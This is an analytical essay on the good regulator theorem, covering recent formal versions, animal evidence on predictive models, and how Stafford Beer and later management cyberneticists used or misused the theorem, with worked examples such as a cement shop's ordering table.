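### Information that a regulator shares with its world

Ruffini released a different theorem in October 2025 and a journal version in February 2026. The theorem measures regulation by compression. The complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs that together produce an output x, and compares the output's complexity with the regulator on and off. The difference, Δ, is large when the regulator turns a complicated output into a simple one.

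"Model" here means shared information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R).

This is the number of bits we save by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately. Ruffini counts the regulator as containing a model of the world if M is greater than zero, give or take a small correction. The main result is

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2<sup>M(W:R) − Δ</sup>,

where C is a constant and P is the probability of one particular pair of programs, given the output. The calculation starts from a prior under which each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. A world whose output is complicated without the regulator must itself have a long description, which makes the pair improbable unless the two descriptions overlap. If Δ is 1,000 bits, a pair that shares 900 bits has a probability of at most C · 2<sup>−100</sup>, and a pair that shares 10 bits has at most C · 2<sup>−990</sup>.

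Ruffini's inference that M is very unlikely to fall far below Δ doesn't follow, because the inequality applies to one pair at a time and there may be an enormous number of pairs. For example, a world could print a fixed sequence of 1,000 coin tosses unless it receives a signal from the regulator, in which case it prints only zeros. If the regulator always sends the signal, Δ is about 1,000 bits, but the regulator's program is very short and can't share more information with the world than it contains. Each such world is extremely improbable, but there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences, and the combined probability of these worlds doesn't shrink as Δ grows. A doorstop works in much the same way on a door that would otherwise bang in the wind.

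Even a large M would not amount to a generative model. Ruffini gives the example of an on/off thermostat whose settings suit how quickly the room warms and cools. Those settings carry information about the room, so the thermostat counts as containing a model of it, but it need not predict anything.

### From one task to many

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to a predictive model by requiring more of the agent. The agent faces many tasks that amount to bets. For example, it might have to bet in advance on whether an action will lead to a given result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. Performance is measured by regret, the proportion of the best achievable success rate that the agent loses. If one bet succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, an agent that picks the worse bet one time in ten has a regret of 7.5 per cent.

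Low regret limits how often an agent can bet wrongly when the odds are clear. Nayebi proves that if the agent can see the full state of its environment, an observer can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's bets. The estimate improves as n grows. When n is 1, the agent doesn't need an accurate model, which Nayebi connects with the constant policies that can satisfy the good regulator theorem. If the agent sees only part of the state, its memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different bets.

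This is a much better argument for internal models than the 1970 theorem, although the tasks already require prediction. It applies to brains only to the extent that animals face a similar range of tasks and do well at them.

### Evidence from animals

Some animals catch moving prey using simple feedback, though the task seems to require prediction. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the flights of robber flies and killer flies in three dimensions. A feedback controller accounted for both species' interceptions. The fly turns in response to the rotation of its line of sight to the prey, which puts it on a collision course. *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target* (2022) explains that the robber fly doesn't have to calculate that course from the target's distance, speed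 and heading.

Flight paths may also fail to reveal the mechanism. Dragonflies that hunt from a perch catch 83 to 97 per cent of the prey they pursue. According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* (2016), several other strategies fit their paths at least as well as the one attributed to the flies. We can therefore learn little from a high success rate about whether an animal has a model.

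Mistakes and early movements can be more informative. In *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* (2021), human pursuers sometimes changed direction before they could have seen the target turn, and sometimes when it never turned. An internal prediction can explain a response to a turn that didn't happen, but feedback from the target's turn can't, so this is the kind of evidence that the test Seth and colleagues proposed requires.

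*Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (2024) found that two separate forecasts, one of the fish's own motion and one of the prey's, best fitted the behaviour of hunting fish. It suggests that these forecasts rely on internal models in the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement. Zebrafish have models there that relate their swimming to the visual motion it produces, and they can update these models through experience.

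Recordings from neurons give more direct evidence of prediction. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* (2025) examined the neurons that respond most strongly when a sound fails to match a mouse's running. Their activity rose when the mouse started to run and fell when a sound played, as we'd expect if these neurons subtract the sound from a prediction based on movement. In *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability* (2025), mice heard sounds that predicted particular touches to their whiskers. Some neurons in the parietal cortex responded in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual touch.

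These findings are evidence that brains make predictions, but a generative model also has to represent the hidden causes of sensations. A mouse could learn that one sound precedes one touch without representing whatever causes both. To show that an animal's brain contains a generative model, researchers would need to find neural activity that follows a hidden cause even when the sensations it produces change, and show that the animal uses that activity in tasks it hasn't practised. They would also need to interfere with the supposed model and predict the resulting errors. With the fish, for example, they could alter how much visual motion each tail beat produces, let the cerebellum adapt, and then restore the normal relation. If the fish use the same model to hunt, they should at first misjudge the prey's motion by an amount researchers can calculate in advance.

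## How does management cybernetics use the theorem, and does the proof support it?

Management cybernetics applies the science of control to companies, governments and other organisations. Its founder, Stafford Beer (1926–2002), is best known for the viable system model, which describes the five functions an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. Beer based the model mainly on Ashby's law of requisite variety. Later management writers relied more than Beer did on the good regulator theorem, citing it as proof that managers need good models.

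### The viable system model

Beer calls a system viable if it is capable of independent existence. Beer, in *Brain of the Firm*, first published in 1972 and extended in 1981, divides a viable organisation into five systems:

| System | What it does | In a manufacturing firm |
|---|---|---|
| One | Carries out the basic operations | Divisions that make and sell products |
| Two | Coordinates the operations so that they don't disrupt one another | Production figures that all divisions share |
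| Three | Controls the firm's internal workings in the present | Directors of operations |
| Four | Watches the outside world and prepares for the future | Directors of development |
| Five | Sets policy and decides what the organisation is for | The board |

The same five functions recur at every level. Each operation in System One is itself a viable system, and the firm is one operation within a larger system, such as an industry. The five systems are functions, not departments, so the owner of a small bakery might carry out several of them.

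System Two is the least familiar of the five. Beer imagines a division whose output falls because of trouble in one of its processes. Its managers may be too proud or too hopeful to clearly warn the several other divisions that depend on its product. Those divisions start to hoard stock, the finance department objects to the cost, and soon everyone is "playing poker". System Two prevents this by sending the same figures to all the divisions at once.

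Beer expects to find models in several of these systems. The routine controls in Systems One and Two contain models of standard behaviour, and they measure errors against these norms. System Three needs an up-to-date model of the firm's internal workings to keep them stable. System Four "must contain a model – some model – of the corporation", and it must also represent the outside world. If that representation didn't match the world, Beer says, the firm would be hallucinating. "Simulation" is one of the labels on System Four in the diagram in Beer's appendix to *Diagnosing the System* (1985).

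Beer argues that System Four must contain a model of the firm, because without one senior managers would have no idea what sort of firm they were running. He doesn't cite the good regulator theorem for this claim. The model may be scattered around the firm in people's heads, and nobody need think of it as a model. This makes the claim hard to deny but also weak, since any idea that managers have of their firm counts as a model, even a confused or outdated one.

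### What Beer built the model on

The bibliography of *Brain of the Firm* lists two of Ashby's books but not his 1970 paper with Conant. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) recounts the model's origins and reprints eleven formal rules from his book *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). Eight of them are explicitly about variety, the number of states a system can be in. The only one he calls a theorem is about recursion, the repetition of the same pattern at each level. None of the eleven rules requires a regulator to be or contain a model.

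The dates also count against a large role for the theorem. Beer says he devised the model in the early 1950s as a set of interlocking homeostats, feedback loops that return to balance after a disturbance. He published the basis of the approach in 1959 and 1960, a decade before Conant and Ashby's paper. The theorem therefore couldn't have been the original reason for the model, though citing it later could have added support.

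Beer makes clear that the original reason was Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he writes "stands to management science as Newton's Laws stand to physics". The historian Andrew Pickering likewise names the homeostat and this law as the defining features of Beer's cybernetics in his chapter on Beer in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010).

The law supports different advice from the theorem. Beer gives the example of psychiatry, which has a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments. Finer diagnoses don't help if they all lead to the same few treatments. By the same reasoning, a manager with only two possible responses gains little from a model that distinguishes fifty situations. The manager needs more responses, or fewer kinds of situation to deal with.

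Beer also had his own definition of a model, which is stricter than Conant and Ashby's. He required a homomorphism, a mapping f that preserves relations such as addition:

f(a₁ + a₂) = f(a₁) + f(a₂).

For example, an accountant who converts each shift's output into costs and adds the results should get the same answer as one who adds the outputs first. The 1970 proof has no such requirement. Beer also saw that merging things loses information, so a costing model that treats three shifts as identical can't show which one performed badly. He thought this acceptable as long as the merging was deliberate, because a simpler model needs less data.

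### Project Cybersyn

Beer's largest project was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's government had nationalised hundreds of companies and wanted to coordinate them. *Beer's ideas* (Berrisford, 2017) describes the system, Project Cybersyn, drawing largely on a *New Yorker* article by Evgeny Morozov. Factories sent figures such as fuel stocks to a central computer by telex. If a figure stayed outside its normal range for too long, an alert went up to the next of four levels: firm, branch, sector and the whole economy. The first working version was ready in February 1973, and the project ended with the coup that September.

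Cybersyn involved several kinds of model. Analysts described each factory's processes and the resources it used. The statistical monitoring needed a norm for each figure so that the computer could distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Beer's references for the Chilean work include a 1971 paper by Harrison and Stevens on Bayesian forecasting, which revises a forecast as each new figure arrives. The economic simulator was meant to let planners see the likely results of their decisions before they acted. In Beer's terms, the monitoring served System Three and the simulator System Four.

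Neither the alerts nor the simulator was a model in the theorem's sense. Alerts warned managers that something was wrong, but they didn't assign an action to each state of the factory. The simulator was for prediction, which plays no part in the 1970 proof.

The theorem is also missing from Beer's references for his chapters on Chile. He asks there whether the computers and the operations room were needed at all, and answers that a new government has to find and solve problems quickly because it has only a short time before the old system learns how to resist it.

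Two episodes suggest that speed of communication mattered more than the quality of the models. In 1972 a strike by truck drivers threatened to paralyse the country, and the government used the telex machines to help industries share fuel, which required a good network but no simulation. In the other, the manager of a cement factory noticed that coal was running short and travelled to the mine to resolve the shortage. Cybersyn's warning was accurate but arrived several days later, too late to be useful.

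### From Clemson's laws to model-based management

The theorem is more prominent in the work of Beer's successors. Clemson (2019), in *What is Management Cybernetics?*, recalls that he and Allenna Leonard drew up a list of 22 laws, principles and theorems in 1982 or 1983. The list appeared in his 1984 textbook, and Berrisford (2020) goes through it item by item in *Clemson's ideas*. Requisite variety is number 17, and the Conant–Ashby theorem is number 18, stated in the exact words of the 1970 paper's title.

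The title leaves out the conditions that the proof depends on. A colleague of Clemson's suggested that readers replace the word "system" in each law with the name of their own organisation. A hospital director who did this would read that every good regulator of the hospital must be a model of the hospital. The director might take this as practical advice, and would have no way of knowing that it applies only to a regulator that no other could outperform.

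Markus Schwaninger of the University of St Gallen went further and built a research programme around models. His paper *Model-based management (MBM)* (2010) sets out the roles that different types of model play in organisations. According to *A manifesto for model-based management*, which introduced a special journal issue on the subject, the paper uses the theorem to establish the need for "high-quality models". The publisher's description of *Modellbasiertes Management* (2014), a volume of conference papers, more strongly presents the theorem as the foundation of the field and takes it to mean that a management process can be no more effective than the model it is based on.

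The proof doesn't establish either claim, because it contains no scale of quality for models.

The idea that a model limits effectiveness has some support, but it comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety rather than the theorem. Suppose a manager follows a fixed rule based only on what a model shows, and the model distinguishes only busy weeks from quiet ones. The manager then has at most two responses, and Ashby's law limits what two responses can achieve.

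In the later *Model-based Management*, Schwaninger (2015) offers a better reason to value models, which is that they help managers understand the structures that produce patterns of behaviour and so design better policies. The theorem doesn't address how people find good policies, but researchers could test this claim by comparing managers who use such models with managers who don't.

### A stock manager with a table

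A simple case shows how little the theorem asks of a manager. Suppose a shop sells 20, 50 or 80 bags of cement a week, each equally often, and its supplier delivers on the day of the order. At the end of each week the manager looks up the week's sales in a table and orders the amount shown:

| Bags sold | Bags ordered |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 |

If the outcome is the change in stock over the week, it is always zero, so its entropy is 0 bits and no other policy can do better. The table assigns exactly one order to each level of sales, so it meets the theorem's condition and the manager counts as a "model" of demand. But the manager need not know who buys cement or why, and a new clerk could follow the table equally well.

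A table that always added ten bags to the order would score the same because the stock would grow predictably, by ten bags every week, even though the shop would eventually run out of room.

Now suppose that deliveries take a week, so that each order has to match the following week's sales. Suppose also that sales follow a regular cycle of 20, 50 and 80. The old table would make the stock fall by 30 in two weeks out of three and rise by 60 in the other, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. A new table brings it back to zero:

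| Bags sold this week | Bags ordered for next week |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50 |
| 50 | 80 |
| 80 | 20 |

This table anticipates demand, so whoever wrote it must have noticed the cycle. But neither the clerk who uses it nor its author needs to know why demand varies. An author who believed that the tides caused the cycle would have written the same table and had the same success, so good regulation doesn't even show that the manager's explanation is true.

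An explicit model becomes valuable when circumstances change. Suppose the cycle comes from a single builder, who then reverses the order of the jobs. Sales now run 80, 50, 20, and the table again leaves 0.92 bits. The clerk can only keep following the old table, while a manager who knows about the builder can call to ask about the new schedule and write a new table. This is a strong argument for the kind of model Beer wanted in System Four, but it goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover how anyone finds a new policy.

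### Where organisations strain the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the states and the effects of each action are fixed, but in a real organisation they rarely stay the same for long. Beer classed the company, like the brain and the economy, as an "exceedingly complex" system, and he doubted that anyone would ever fully describe an economy. He also thought a firm had to keep abandoning its plans in order to stay in touch with the world.

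Beer's version of Ashby's scheme has a table of outcomes, much like the theorem's function ψ, but Beer treated the table as a closed box. He had learned in the army that enemies don't reveal their rules. The proof doesn't require the regulator to know ψ, but a manager who wanted to work out the best policy would need to know it or learn about it by trial and error.

Organisations also have many regulators. In Beer's example of the hoarding divisions, each division's stock policy changes the conditions that the others face. The theorem could apply to all the managers as one regulator if they shared a goal and full information, but the hoarding starts because they share neither. When people try to outguess each other, randomness can also be useful. If a tax office published a fixed rule for choosing whom to audit, evaders would stay just outside it, so the office does better to pick some returns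 at random. Randomness has no benefit in the proof because the states there don't react to the regulator's policy.

People in an organisation don't always agree on its goal, either. Beer worked on a health system and found as many views of its purpose as there were interests involved. In Chile he had taken System Five to be President Allende, until Allende told him that it was the people. The theorem can't settle such disagreements, because it measures a regulator only by how predictable the outcomes are.

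### Berrisford's objection

Graham Berrisford, who writes on the design of business systems, objects to calling an organisation a system. He argues that, for Ashby, a system is an observer's description of some regular behaviour that interests the observer. Different observers can therefore find different systems in the same company. A business such as IBM has too many variables for any single description to cover, and its employees can act in ways that nobody has modelled.

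Beer had answers to much of this. In his 1989 paper he accepts that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary, that observers attribute purposes to it, and that people, unlike bodily organs, can resign. His model requires somebody to perform the function, but not a particular person, although he had known businesses to fail after losing one man who brought in 85 per cent of their sales. In *Design for a self-regenerating organization*, Geoghegan and Pangaro argue that Ashby's formal work can apply to human organisations because he specified a brain-like system without saying what it had to be made of.

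Berrisford's objection holds against applying the theorem to a whole company, but it does not rule out applying the theorem to a few chosen variables, such as the cement shop's sales and orders. The conclusion then covers only those variables, so a shop with a perfect ordering table may still be badly run.

Berrisford is less strict about the word "model". He accepts the theorem as a foundation for much of his own work and takes it to mean that regulators "have and use" models. He adds that a richer model makes an animal or a business more adaptable. The 1970 proof supports neither statement, since the clerk's table satisfies the theorem and the proof does not cover adaptation.

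Despite these objections, managers can still use the viable system model as a diagnostic aid. Beer wrote that a model cannot be proved, only tested by whether it withstands attempts to falsify it. He used his own to look for missing or failing functions, which a consultant can do without the theorem. If System Four is weak, for example, the board may return to running daily operations, which its members know from their earlier jobs, and nobody plans ahead.

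Beer claimed that an experienced user could find about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so. That is modest evidence, because a good consultant with a different checklist might do the same. Schwaninger (2019), in *Governance for intelligent organizations*, reports support from case studies and a large-scale empirical study, which is the right sort of evidence for a practical tool. The most useful comparison would be with other diagnostic methods applied to the same organisations.

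Some of Beer's claims would be hard to test even then. He says in *Brain of the Firm* that there is always a System Four, even if nobody recognises it, because whatever informs the top managers counts as one. Yet his 1989 paper describes what goes wrong in its "effective absence". If a firm did well for decades without a planning department, it could count as having a hidden System Four, and if it failed, it could count as lacking an effective one. To avoid fitting the label to the outcome, researchers would have to judge each firm's System Four before they knew how the firm had fared.
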